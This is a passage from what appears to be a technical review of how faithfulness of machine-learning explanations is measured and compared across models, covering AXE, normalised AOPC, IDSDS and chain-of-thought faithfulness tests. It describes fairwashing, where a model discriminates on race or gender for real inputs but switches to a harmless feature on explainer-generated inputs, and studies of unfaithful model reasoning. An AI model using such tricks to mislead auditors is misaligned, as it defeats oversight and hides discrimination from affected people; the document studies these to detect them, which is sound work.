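Dembinsky and colleagues leave agreement between models out of their definition of consistency. They trace one version of this requirement to a framework by Robnik-Šikonja and Bohanec that later authors adopted. They argue against it by citing Anders and colleagues, who showed that two models with the same outward behaviour can have radically different inner workings.

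Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, go further. When several models are equally accurate, they want explanations to help people choose between them, for example by exposing one that relies on race. They propose three principles for any measure of explanation quality:

- **Local contextualization:** it should allow the explanation to change with the input.
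- **Model relativism:** it should favour different explanations for models that work differently.
- **On-manifold evaluation:** it should ignore what the model does with inputs unlike the real data.

They use the first two principles to argue against tests that compare an explanation with an ideal one. For linear models, researchers often take the model's weights as the ideal. Suppose one model has weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and another has 0.5 and 0.3. The six comparison measures that Rawal and colleagues examine use only the order or signs of the features, so they give any explanation the same score for both models. The weights are also the same for every input, so this ideal can't reflect the lender's different reasons for refusing Ana and Ben.

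The example with 0.7 and 0.5 is less damaging than they suggest. Comparing the sizes of the weights would distinguish the two models, so the fault lies in these six measures, not in having an ideal. They have a stronger objection to using a fixed ideal for each input, such as the region that people mark in a photograph. Like other tests of plausibility, a comparison with such an ideal would reward a heat map that highlights the dog even if the model relied on the grass.

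### Recovering predictions from the top features

Rawal and colleagues propose a measure called AXE, which needs neither an ideal explanation nor altered inputs. It tests whether the features an explanation ranks highest are enough to predict the model's output:

1. Take the n features with the largest attributions for an input.
2. Using only those features, find the k most similar inputs in the data set.
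3. Guess the model's prediction for the input from its predictions for those k neighbours.
4. Repeat for every input. AXE is the share of guesses that match the model's predictions.

The algorithm as printed doesn't exclude the input from its own neighbours. With k = 1, the guess could repeat the answer, so k has to be larger.

Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on fairwashing, in which someone disguises a discriminatory model. The model bases its decisions on race or gender for realistic inputs but switches to a harmless feature for the artificial inputs that SHAP or LIME generate, so their explanations point to the harmless feature. Rawal and colleagues built ten such cases from one lending and two criminal justice data sets, and checked whether each measure scored the true explanation above the false ones.

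AXE succeeded in all ten. The prediction gap on important features, which is closely related to comprehensiveness, failed in three, and its counterpart for unimportant features failed in seven. In one lending case, AXE scored the explanation that named gender at 1.00 and the false one at 0.68, while the prediction gap gave the better score to the false one, 0.148 to 0.032.

However, AXE would not distinguish models A and B. It takes only a model's predictions on the data set from the model, so two models with identical predictions always get identical scores for the same explanation. Either warning sign is enough to recover either model's predictions, so "debt collector" gets a perfect score as an explanation of A, which never uses it. Rawal and colleagues say only that AXE can distinguish models whose predictions differ. That leaves their second and third principles in conflict for A and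 B, because the two models work differently but their predictions differ only on inputs unlike the real data.

### Six networks and 138 images

In *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) wanted to know whether networks that predict how authentic an image looks to people can also reveal which parts of the image people respond to. If networks that predict equally well highlight different parts, it is hard to justify choosing one network's heat map over another's.

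They used 1,367 AI-generated images that 25 people had rated for authenticity. They took six image networks that other researchers had already trained, kept the weights fixed, and trained a small readout on top of each to predict the ratings. They did this ten times per architecture, with different starting weights and different divisions of the data. They then pruned each variant by removing channels from the network's last convolutional layer as long as doing so improved its predictions on the test images. Finally, they compared heat maps for 138 test images. All the figures below are correlations:

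| Architecture | Predictions and human ratings | The same, with image quality held constant | Grad-CAM maps of the ten variants | LIME maps of the ten variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ResNet152 | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| EfficientNetB3 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| VGG19 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
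| VGG16 | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.85 |

Explanations agreed closely within each architecture, although less so on the most important regions. For DenseNet161 and EfficientNetB3, the top 5% of pixels in two variants' Grad-CAM maps overlapped by an average of only 0.41 and 0.46, where 1 means the same pixels. Agreement between architectures was much lower. Grad-CAM maps correlated moderately among the four non-VGG networks, and LIME maps generally correlated weakly. A third explainer, which masks small squares of the image, gave correlations near zero for every pair except the two VGG networks, which reached 0.35.

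The study's design partly explains the contrast between the two kinds of agreement. The ten variants of an architecture share the same fixed network, so their agreement shows only that the ten readouts use similar features from that network. Swamy's experiment with models of student performance retrained the whole model each time, and the explanations changed a lot. Masking was too slow to run on all ten variants, so we don't know how well two variants of one architecture agree under it and can't say how much of the near-zero agreement is noise. Noise is less of a concern for the Grad-CAM result, because Re Depaolini and Hasson averaged the ten maps for each architecture before comparing architectures.

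The study has evidence that, for the VGG networks, the disagreement reflects a real difference in what the models use. People's ratings of authenticity and image quality had a correlation of 0.84, so a network can predict one fairly well by tracking the other. Once the researchers held quality constant, the VGG predictions were almost unrelated to authenticity, while those of the other four networks were still weakly related to it. The VGG heat maps also looked different from the rest. Quality and authenticity are like the two warning signs, except that they sometimes differ in the real data, so the researchers could tell which one the VGG networks followed.

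The average of all 60 variants' predictions correlated with the human ratings at 0.73, higher than the predictions of any single architecture. This fits the idea that the networks use partly different evidence, though averaging would also cancel some random error. Re Depaolini and Hasson conclude that heat maps from such models are weak evidence about human perception.

### Finding out why two explanations differ

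*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) raises the question of whether explanations are faithful when they differ for the same prediction. They may not be, but faithful explanations can also differ. Two experiments separate the main causes. One reruns the explainer on a single model to test whether its explanations are repeatable. The other changes one feature at a time in the same input and compares the responses of two models that predict alike.

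| Why the explanations differ | Rerunning the explainer on one model | Changing one feature alone |
|---|---|---|
| Explainer noise | Explanations vary about as much as they do between models | Both models respond alike |
| The models use different features that carry the same information | Explanations barely vary | The models respond differently, but they agree on real inputs |
| The models use different information | Explanations barely vary | The models respond differently, and they disagree on some real inputs |

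If the explainer gives steady results and the models respond alike to every change, including changes to several features at once, the explainer is probably wrong about at least one of the models.

The second experiment is decisive. By training pools of networks, Apicella and colleagues showed which part of training leads to different attributions, but they compared only the attributions and made no causal claim about the networks' internal workings. For the lender, the second experiment means giving models A and B an applicant who has missed payments but has had no calls from a debt collector. A refuses the applicant and B approves, as their explanations imply.

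Such an applicant is unlike anyone in the records, so on-manifold evaluation would exclude the result. But A and B differ only on such applicants, and a real person with only one of the signs may well apply after the lender has chosen a model. With images, the experiment has the same problem with unnatural inputs as the removal tests, so it may be better to look for real images that have one feature without the other, as sometimes happens with quality and authenticity.

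Matching explanations need the same check. Suppose model D refuses applicants who have either warning sign, and model E refuses only those who have both. For an applicant with both signs, both SHAP values are +0.25 under each model, as they are under C. Yet D would refuse an applicant whose only warning sign is missed payments, and E would approve the loan.

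## Can explanation scores be compared between models?

Models D and E have the same correct explanation for an applicant with both warning signs, but a removal test gives the two explanations very different scores. If the tester removes one sign, D still refuses the applicant, so comprehensiveness for that feature is 0. E approves the loan, so comprehensiveness is 1.

Even so, researchers often compare such scores between models, for example to argue that a new training method makes explanations more faithful. In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) found eleven studies at leading machine learning venues that compare AOPC across models. Five of them propose ways to train models that are easier to interpret.

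### Two linear models with perfect explanations

The problem arises even when features don't interact. Edin and colleagues start with two linear models of four on-off features. Model 1 has weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and model 2 has weights of 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. With all four features on, both models output 1, and the correct attributions are simply the weights. Removing the features from the highest attribution down gives these total falls in output:

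| | 1 removed | 2 removed | 3 removed | 4 removed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Model 2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.90 |

The averages are AOPC scores for comprehensiveness, without the initial zero in the usual formula. Both explanations are perfect, but model 2 scores higher because it relies mostly on one feature and loses most of its output at the first step. It also does better on sufficiency, which Edin and colleagues measure by removing features in order from lowest attribution to highest. Model 2 averages 0.35 and model 1 averages 0.50, where lower is better. Edin and colleagues accept that relying on few features may be a good quality in a model, but they would measure it separately, by the entropy (spread) of the attributions.

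A wrong explanation of one model can even score higher than a perfect explanation of another. If an explanation swaps the top two features of model 2, the falls become 0.2, 0.9, 1 and 1. Their average is 0.775, while a perfect explanation of model 1 scores 0.75.

Edin and colleagues therefore rescale each score between the lowest and highest that any order of removal could produce for that model and input:

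Normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest possible AOPC) / (highest possible AOPC − lowest possible AOPC)

For model 1, the limits are 0.50 and 0.75, so the perfect explanation scores (0.75 − 0.50)/(0.75 − 0.50) = 1. For model 2, the limits are 0.35 and 0.90, and the perfect explanation again scores 1. The explanation with the swapped features scores (0.775 − 0.35)/0.55 = 0.77.

This formula comes from the paper's algorithm. The displayed equation subtracts the highest value in the numerator instead of the lowest, which would give a perfect explanation 0 and the worst one −1. This appears to be a slip, and it remains in the version Edin and colleagues published at a conference in July 2025.

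Two older corrections would not have helped here. In one of them, *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) scaled the scores by the total fall in the model's output when its input is emptied. This removed a tendency for weaker models to look better on sufficiency. If a model gives a probability of 0.6 to the full text and 0.5 to an empty one, its probability can fall by only about 0.1, whatever the explanation. But the output of both linear models falls from 1 to 0, a total fall of 1, so scaling by it would leave their scores at 0.75 and 0.90.

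*Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (Zhao and Aletras, 2024) uses the same scaling, then divides by the score of a random explanation. Removal in random order scores 0.625 on average for both linear models, so the perfect explanations would score 1.20 and 1.44.

Interactions between features shift the limits further. Edin and colleagues' other two models treat features 1 and 2 as a pair worth 0.7, and features 3 and 4 as a pair worth 0.3. In the OR model, either feature adds the pair's full value, while the AND model requires both. Possible AOPC scores for comprehensiveness run from 0.325 to 0.6 for the OR model and from 0.65 to 0.925 for the AND model, so the worst explanation of the AND model scores higher than the best explanation of the OR model.

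### How normalising changes the rankings

Edin and colleagues then examined twelve publicly available language models and eight explainers on five collections of texts. Three contain reviews (Yelp, IMDB and SST-2), one contains news articles (AG-News), and one contains pairs of sentences (SNLI), where the task is to decide whether one follows from the other.

Trying every order of removal gave the limits for short Yelp reviews, which had a median of five words. The upper limit was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on IMDB reviews and around 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp reviews, so an AOPC of 0.25 would be close to perfect for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model. The limits also vary from text to text. For "dull, clumsy film", the highest AOPC any explanation could get was 0.25.

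Trying every order soon becomes impractical, since a 12-word text has 479 million of them. (It has only 4,096 different sets of missing words, so a program that stored the results would need no more than 4,096 runs of the model.) For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use a beam search:

1. Start with nothing removed.
2. Extend each stored order by every word it doesn't yet contain.
3. Keep the B orders with the highest total falls so far, and drop the rest.
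4. Repeat until the orders include every word. The best one gives the upper limit.
5. Run the search again, keeping the lowest totals, to get the lower limit.

On the short texts, this gave nearly the same rankings as the exhaustive search. On the longer texts, they compared the rankings before and after normalising with Kendall's coefficient, which is the share of pairs that stay in the same order minus the share that swap:

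| Texts | Models, comprehensiveness | Models, sufficiency | Explainers, comprehensiveness | Explainers, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

A coefficient of 0.25 means that 37.5% of the pairs swapped places. Normalising generally changed the ranking of models more than the ranking of explainers, especially on sufficiency. Edin and colleagues call this pattern consistent across all the data sets, but on sufficiency for SNLI, the models kept their order and some explainers swapped. The SNLI and AG-News results come from only three models each.

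Normalising changes the explainers' average ranking because it gives more weight to texts with a narrow range of possible scores, though it can't change their order on any single text. Suppose AOPC can range from 0 to 0.2 on one text and from 0 to 0.8 on another. Explainer P scores 0.2 and 0.4, and explainer Q scores 0.1 and 0.6. Q has the higher raw average, 0.35 to 0.30, but P has the higher normalised average, 0.75 to 0.625. Edin and colleagues consider raw scores good enough for ranking explainers on one model, though they say their tests don't cover enough models and tasks to settle the question.

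They did not rerun any of the eleven studies, so we don't know how many of the conclusions would change. But the doubt is serious for the five studies of training methods, because a method that made a model rely on fewer words would raise comprehensiveness scores even if the explanations became no more accurate.

Normalising is also slow. A beam search of width B needs about B × N² runs of the model for a text of N words or word pieces. With N = 100 and B = 5, that is 50,000 runs, which took about a minute with BERT on a powerful graphics card. A text of 512 word pieces took about ten minutes. AG-News required a B of 1,000, or about 1.4 million runs for a typical 37-word article. Edin and colleagues suspect that a narrow search misses the best orders because some words in these articles matter only in combination. The limits don't depend on the explainer, so researchers can calculate them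 once for each model and set of texts.

Choosing another removal measure may not avoid the problem. One alternative counts the features a tester must remove before the predicted class changes, but that number will also be smaller for a model that relies on fewer features. Another, sensitivity-n, requires the attributions of any removed set to add up to the fall in output. If a model outputs 1 when either of two features is on, and both are on, removing one changes nothing, so each attribution would have to be 0. But removing both lowers the output by 1, so the two attributions would also have to add up to 1.

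### Calibration and artificial birds

Models also differ in how confident they are. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, point out that changing a model's calibration (how well its confidence matches its accuracy) is enough to change a deletion score. Suppose a two-class model's raw score for its predicted class is 4 points above the other class, and removing a patch of the image cuts the lead to 2. The probability of the predicted class falls by 0.10, from 0.98 to 0.88. Halving all the raw scores would leave every predicted class the same, but removing the same patch would then lower the probability by 0.15, from 0.88 to 0.73.

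They solve this by comparing only rankings and making sure that incomplete images are familiar to the model. They had first tried this on artificial images in *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023), which has 50 imaginary species, each with its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. The data set has 50,000 training images and 500 test images. To remove a beak, the software redraws the bird without one, so there is no grey patch or hole where the beak was.

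The training set also includes birds with missing parts. If several species share the parts that remain, the model learns to treat those species as equally good answers. One of the tests correlates the attribution given to each part with the fall in the model's output when that part is missing. Because each model gets the same birds with the same parts missing, the researchers could compare 24 combinations of models and explainers.

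They report the model's accuracy alongside the explanation scores, because a very simple model may be easy to explain but bad at the task. They also report the share of background objects that the model ignores, because an explanation that highlights everything could score well if the model responds to the whole picture.

The "ground truth" in this data set is still an approximation. Removing one part at a time treats the parts as independent, which Hesse and colleagues acknowledge may not be true of real models. Their published scores seem easy to reproduce, though. *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) repeated the one-part test with RISE and came within 0.005 of the original result on all three networks.

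### A ranking test for photographs

Nobody can redraw a photograph without a beak, so the 2024 study uses square patches. The in-domain single-deletion score (IDSDS) works as follows:

1. Divide each image into 16 patches. Fine-tune the model on training images, half of which have one random patch blanked out.
2. Blank out each patch of a test image in turn and record how far the raw score for the correct class falls.
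3. Add up the attributions within each patch.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the 16 sums and the 16 falls, and average it over all test images.

For example, suppose an image has four patches, with falls of 5, 3, 1 and 0.5, and the explanation ranks the top two in the wrong order. The rank correlation is 0.8. Halving the model's raw scores would halve the falls but leave the correlation at 0.8.

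The test also treats explainers more evenly than AOPC does. In Shanklin and colleagues' scheme, an AOPC explanation determines the altered inputs, so two models with different explanations are tested on different inputs. IDSDS tests every model and explainer on the same 16 altered inputs. The blank patches are random, so they can't reveal the class. IDSDS also uses one fine-tuned model for all explainers, whereas ROAR trains new models for each.

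Hesse and colleagues tested 23 explainers. These are some of the results for ResNet50, with and without fine-tuning, and for the one-part test on FunnyBirds:

| Explainer | Photographs, no fine-tuning | Photographs, IDSDS | FunnyBirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, random baseline | 0.261 | 0.255 | 0.562 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.342 | 0.236 | 0.555 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.208 | 0.196 | 0.587 |
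| RISE | 0.192 | 0.131 | 0.576 |
| Gradient-times-input | 0.056 | 0.070 | 0.545 |

Grad-CAM ranked first before the model was fine-tuned on images with blank patches, but Integrated Gradients ranked above it afterwards. The better baseline for Integrated Gradients differed between real and artificial images, so good results on FunnyBirds don't guarantee good results on photographs. The ranking of explainers on photographs was otherwise stable, with a correlation of at least 0.96 between different kinds of blank patch and at least 0.996 between repeated fine-tuning runs.

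Ignoring the signs of attributions had improved scores on older deletion tests, but here it halved the best explainer's score, from 0.255 to 0.125. Two networks whose design makes them easier to explain scored higher than any explainer on ResNet50. B-cos scored 0.314, and BagNet, which adds up evidence from small pieces of the image, scored 0.797.

Most explainers scored higher on VGG16 than on ResNet50 and lower on ViT, a vision transformer. Scores fell as networks became deeper or wider. They rose when Hesse and colleagues removed batch normalisation (a step that rescales values inside the network), and rose again for almost all explainers when they also removed the constant terms. Explaining the raw class score worked better than explaining the probability.

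More accurate networks also tended to have lower scores. Hesse and colleagues see this as the first large-scale evidence for the often-mentioned trade-off between accuracy and explainability.

### Does fine-tuning change the model?

A score for the fine-tuned model is useful only if that model resembles the one people want explained. Fine-tuning barely changed accuracy for most networks, though it raised BagNet's by 4.2 points. Hesse and colleagues also compared the probabilities for the correct class before and after fine-tuning. The average difference was 0.049 for ResNet50 and 0.028 for VGG16, compared with 0.133 between the original ResNet50 and VGG16. Grad-CAM maps changed by 0.047 for ResNet50 and 0.039 for VGG16, compared with 0.193 between the two networks.

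Hesse and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned models still use very similar features. The resemblance is strong, but by the first measure, fine-tuning moved ResNet50 more than a third of the way to a completely different network. Similar outputs can also come from different features, as with models A and B. The safest course is to deploy the fine-tuned model itself, which they consider equally suitable for practical use.

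### When most patches hardly matter

A rank correlation gives every patch the same weight, including patches of sky whose removal changes almost nothing. The order of such patches is largely noise, which no explainer can predict. If only one of the 16 patches matters and an explainer correctly ranks it first, but the order of the other 15 is random, the correlation will average 0.18. If four patches matter and the explainer ranks all four correctly, it will average 0.58. A score of 0.25 on ResNet50 may therefore be less of a failure than it looks.

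This could also distort comparisons between models. If a network has several sources of evidence for each class, removing one patch makes little difference and the falls are harder to rank. For each image, Hesse and colleagues removed the patch that did the most damage and measured accuracy again. Their figures partly fit this explanation:

| Network (fine-tuned) | Accuracy | Accuracy without worst patch | Loss in points | IDSDS compared with ResNet50 |
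|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 70.6% | 43.4% | 27.1 | Higher |
| VGG16 | 72.1% | 46.3% | 25.8 | Higher |
| ResNet50 | 76.9% | 54.0% | 23.0 | – |
| ResNet152 | 78.8% | 57.5% | 21.3 | Lower |
| ViT | 82.7% | 64.6% | 18.2 | Lower |
| BagNet | 68.4% | 55.2% | 13.2 | Much higher |

Apart from BagNet, the networks least affected by removing a patch have the lowest scores. Part of the trade-off between accuracy and explainability could therefore come from the test itself. The test can't explain all of it, though, because BagNet is the least affected of all and still scores by far the highest. The problem gets worse with more patches. With 64, most explainers scored between 0 and 0.06.

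One way to check is to measure the falls twice, with two kinds of blank patch, and correlate the two sets. If a model's own falls correlate at only 0.4, we shouldn't expect an explainer to do much better, so a score of 0.25 is respectable. Redundant evidence is a problem even without noise. In Edin and colleagues' OR model, removing any one feature doesn't change the output, so the falls can't be used to rank the features.

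### Other reasons why scores differ

Neither normalised AOPC nor IDSDS rules out every other cause of a difference between models. Four more need attention:

| Cause | How it affects the score | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | An unsure model has little confidence to lose, and its mistakes may depend on unusual features | Use inputs that both models classify correctly, and report accuracy separately |
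| Tokenisation and length | Models split the same text into different pieces, so each removal takes away a different amount | Add up the attributions for each word and remove whole words |
| Baseline | The replacement value may be familiar to one model and strange to the other | Try several baselines, or train both models on incomplete inputs |
| The explainer's assumptions | The explainer may suit one model's design better | Use several explainers of different types |

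Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, score explanations only for images that a model classifies correctly. This helps, but two models get different images right, so a comparison between them should use only the images both get right, which will tend to be easy ones. Hesse and colleagues raise a similar objection to an earlier study that used only the 250 images its model classified most confidently.

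**Tokenisation and length.** Language models split rare words into pieces. The Spanish word "desagradable" (unpleasant) is one piece for a Spanish BERT model but three for a multilingual one, so removing the top-ranked piece may leave the rest of the word readable. Text length also affects scores. If one piece carries all the evidence and the explanation ranks it first, Edin and colleagues' version of sufficiency is one divided by the number of pieces. That gives 0.25 for a text of four pieces and 0.01 for a text of 100, though the explanation is perfect in both cases.

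Zhao and Aletras tested the effect of tokenisation on French texts. Across five explainers, comprehensiveness averaged 1.51 times the random level for a French RoBERTa model but only 1.06 times for XLM-R, a multilingual model. When they gave XLM-R the French model's way of splitting words, its average rose to 1.37, closing about 70% of the gap. They also had to replace the model's numerical representations of the word pieces, so the change in splitting may not account for the whole increase.

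They also found that explanations were less faithful for larger multilingual models and suggest that larger models are intrinsically harder to explain, but their evidence is mixed. The larger version of XLM-R trailed the French, English and other single-language models by more than the smaller version did on sufficiency, but by about the same amount on comprehensiveness. Their scores have no model-specific limits, so the larger model may score worse simply because it relies on more words.

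Most of the language models in Edin and colleagues' study have a mask token that can replace a removed word. GPT-2 has none, so they used its end-of-text token. GPT-2's sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores were about equal, as if the order in which words were removed hardly mattered. They suspect that end-of-text tokens in the middle of a sentence quickly disrupt the model's predictions. Normalising the scores can't correct this, because the search for the lowest and highest possible scores uses texts with the same misplaced tokens.

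An explainer's assumptions may suit one model better than another. Kowsar and colleagues ranked 11 explainers separately for each model, on ImageNet and ten collections of medical images. On one group of eye scans, SmoothGrad was the best explainer for ResNet50, but it came last overall for ViT. On the medical images, the ranking also differed between ViT and CLIP, which have the same architecture but different training. Somebody who used only SmoothGrad might conclude that ResNet50 is easier to explain than ViT, even though a different explainer would have worked well for ViT. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) cites earlier work in which gradient-based explainers were less faithful for convolutional networks because of their pooling layers, which merge neighbouring values.

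An explainer can also score well because its method resembles the test. In *Decomposition of Evidence*, KernelSHAP, which estimates SHAP values from inputs with features deleted, did best on IDSDS but less well on two tests that altered the FunnyBirds images in other ways. Its IDSDS result is unsurprising because KernelSHAP builds its explanation partly from the same drops in model output that IDSDS measures.

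Several of these causes often occur together. Mersha, Yigezu and Kalita (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI Techniques for Encoder-Based Language Models*, tested five models, from TinyBERT to the very large DeBERTa-xlarge, and report that LIME did especially well as the models became more complex. Its agreement with human reasoning reached 0.97 on DeBERTa-xlarge. But the models also differ in training and in how they split words, so size may not be the reason. Agreement with people measures plausibility, and it could rise because a better model uses words that people find sensible.

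### RoBERTa against DistilBERT

A large difference between models' scores can be hard to interpret. Sakib and colleagues reported that, for film reviews in SST-2, the average similarity between explanations within a class was 0.200 for RoBERTa and 0.006 for DistilBERT.

Sakib and colleagues used each model's own tokenizer, so the SHAP values for one review can form lists of different lengths for the two models. This might explain part of RoBERTa's lead, but it can't explain why BERT scored 0.110, since BERT and DistilBERT split words in the same way. Accuracy could matter too, since misclassified reviews lower the similarity. The mask token could also have an effect if one model handles it better than the other. Sampling noise in SHAP has a larger effect when a model's true attributions are small.

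A fairer comparison would use only reviews that both models classify correctly, add up the SHAP values for each word and repeat the SHAP runs. Even then, a higher score for RoBERTa would not show that its explanations were more faithful.

### What a remaining difference can mean

Some differences between models remain after normalisation. On long Yelp reviews, all eight explainers had much higher normalised comprehensiveness for a BERT model than for a RoBERTa model, although both models were trained on IMDB reviews. DecompX, the best of the explainers, traces contributions through every layer of the network. It scored 0.75 for BERT and 0.44 for RoBERTa. Edin and colleagues suggest that explainers make simplifying assumptions, such as independence between features, that fit the RoBERTa model badly, but they say that confirming this would require studying the model's internal workings.

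Their four small models show why caution is needed. The table gives the average AOPC over all 24 orders of removal, which is the expected score of a random explanation, and the AOPC of exact SHAP values. The last two columns give the normalised scores.

| Model | Random | Exact SHAP | Random, normalised | Exact SHAP, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model 1 | 0.625 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Linear model 2 | 0.625 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1 |
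| OR model | 0.417 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 1 |
| AND model | 0.833 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.73 |

SHAP ranks features 1 and 2 first in both the OR model and the AND model. For the AND model, removing feature 1 and then feature 3 is better, because this breaks both pairs and destroys the whole output in two steps. Exact SHAP values therefore score only 0.73, hardly more than a random order. The SHAP values are correct, but they score poorly because the test rewards a good removal order, while SHAP divides credit for the output among the features.

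The score expected by chance also differs from model to model. A score of 0.44 would be better than random for the OR model but worse than random for the other three. Without the random score for the RoBERTa model, we can't tell how bad 0.44 is.

When every order gives the same AOPC, as with models D and E, the formula divides zero by zero. If the AOPC varies only slightly between orders, normalising magnifies the differences, so a report should give the limits as well as the normalised score.

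Both models were also classifying reviews from a different website than the one they were trained on. If RoBERTa adapted less well to Yelp or to masked words, its explanations could score lower for that reason. So the result shows that DecompX's ranking is further from the best order of removal for RoBERTa than for BERT, not that RoBERTa's reasoning is harder for people to understand.

### Comparing models without comparing scores

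*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* suggests a way to use two models without comparing their faithfulness scores. When the models' explanations name different top features, each model must be more sensitive to its own top feature than the other model is. When they name the same top feature, changing it should move both predictions in the same direction.

The rule for different features still depends on the models having similar scales. Suppose changing the feature named for model 1 moves model 1's output by 0.30 and model 2's by 0.03. Changing the feature named for model 2 moves model 1's output by 0.10 and model 2's by 0.07. Both explanations are right about which feature matters more, but model 2 fails because 0.07 is less than 0.10. Comparing the two changes within each model would be better. Both models would then pass, because 0.30 is more than 0.10 for model 1 and 0.07 is more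 than 0.03 for model 2.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

The conditions depend on the claim. To rank explainers for one model, raw AOPC is usually enough. *DocXEval* (2026), an evaluation of explainers for models that read documents, still defines AOPC as an average change in output with no model-specific limits, which is reasonable for that purpose. A claim that an explainer is more faithful for one model than for another needs more:

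1. Both models get the same inputs and classify them correctly.
2. The tester removes the same words or patches from both, and the result holds for more than one baseline.
3. The report gives each model's best possible, worst possible and random scores. For a rank correlation, it gives the agreement between two measurements of the same model's falls.
4. The difference between the models is larger than the difference between training runs of one model. Edin and colleagues recommend normalising even between such runs, because small changes in a model's parameters can move the limits.

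To claim that one model is easier to explain than another, a researcher also needs results from several explainers, including some that don't work by deleting features, and from more than one kind of test. If only one explainer favours the model, the researcher should name that explainer in the claim. For example, other researchers can check the claim that "DecompX ranks words better for this BERT model than for this RoBERTa model when we mask words in Yelp reviews".

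## Can explanations written by language models be compared between models?

Removal tests need a ranking of words or patches, and a language model's written reasons don't include one. If Ana's lender used a language model, the model might write, "Your credit history is short and your debts are high for your income." An explanation like this can describe a relationship between features, but it gives no weights, and the model's decision may have been based on other factors.

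A model can give its reasons after its answer or before it, as chain-of-thought reasoning. In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation has explanatory faithfulness if it describes what determined the answer, and causal faithfulness if the answer depends on the explanation's text. Only reasoning written before the answer can be causally faithful. Asking for reasons may change the answer (*From Plausible to Actionable*, 2026).

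### Changing the input

A common test of whether an explanation is faithful inserts a random word into the input. If the answer changes and the new explanation doesn't mention the word, the explanation fails. In one of Siegel and colleagues' examples, a man is sweeping the ground while someone enters a building, and the model has to judge whether it follows that the man is outdoors. Qwen2.5-72B gave "neutral", meaning that the text leaves the matter open, a probability of 99.8%. When the word "greyish" was added to describe the building, the model gave "entailment" a probability of 93.8%, but its explanation mentioned only the sweeping.

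An explanation that repeats the whole input would always pass, so longer explanations have an advantage. Correlating each word's influence with whether the explanation mentions it prevents this trick, but can favour short explanations instead. Suppose a model's short explanations mention 40% of the inserted words that change its answer and 10% of those that don't, while its long ones mention 80% and 50%. If 100 insertions have no effect for each one that does, the scores are:

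| Measure | Short explanations | Long explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Share of influential words mentioned | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Correlation between influence and mention | 0.10 | 0.06 |

Siegel and colleagues therefore ask each model for explanations of several lengths and plot the two mention rates against each other. Their score, F-AUROC, is the area under the curve. It is 0.5 if mentions are unrelated to influence and 1 if mentions track influence perfectly. Here the curve passes through (0.1, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.8), and the area is 0.71.

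### Removing the reasoning

To test causal faithfulness, Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut a model's reasoning short, added mistakes to it, paraphrased it or replaced it with dots. They compared model sizes with a simpler measure, the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer with and without reasoning. They treated a high share as a sign of unfaithfulness, because the answers apparently didn't depend on the reasoning. In one family of models, the share was lowest at 13 billion parameters and higher for both smaller and larger models.

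Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the experiment on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. They used Llama 2 (7 to 70 billion parameters), Pythia DPO (70 million to 2.8 billion), and FLAN-T5 together with the related FLAN-UL2 (77 million to 20 billion). Pythia DPO showed a similar V shape, but with its lowest point at 1 billion parameters. The weakest models often gave the same answer because they favoured a particular letter, so Bentham and colleagues introduced a correction:

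Normalised unfaithfulness = (share of answers unchanged by reasoning) / (share of letters unchanged when the options are shuffled)

The second share comes from answers without reasoning. After the correction, the weakest models no longer looked unfaithful, but the unfaithfulness scores closely followed accuracy. The R² between the two (the share of the variation in one that a linear fit to the other explains) rose from 0.025 to 0.74. Bentham and colleagues reject the idea that a more accurate model must be less faithful, and they warn against using this measure.

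Three extreme models answering questions with four options show how ability affects both versions of the score:

| Model | Unchanged by reasoning | Unchanged letter after shuffling | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "A" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Guesses at random | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Always right, with or without reasoning | 1 | 0.25 | 4 |

The raw score falls and then rises as ability increases, which gives the V shape. The normalised score is highest for the most able model, partly because a model that knows the answer will still choose it when its letter changes, which makes the divisor smaller. Some of the normalised score's correlation with accuracy may therefore come from the normalisation itself.

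Comparing models only on questions that are equally hard for them wouldn't fix this test. If a model's answers with and without reasoning are both right, they must be the same, and if only one is right, they must differ. So once we know whether each answer is right, the test adds information only on questions the model gets wrong both times.

### Planted mistakes and hard questions

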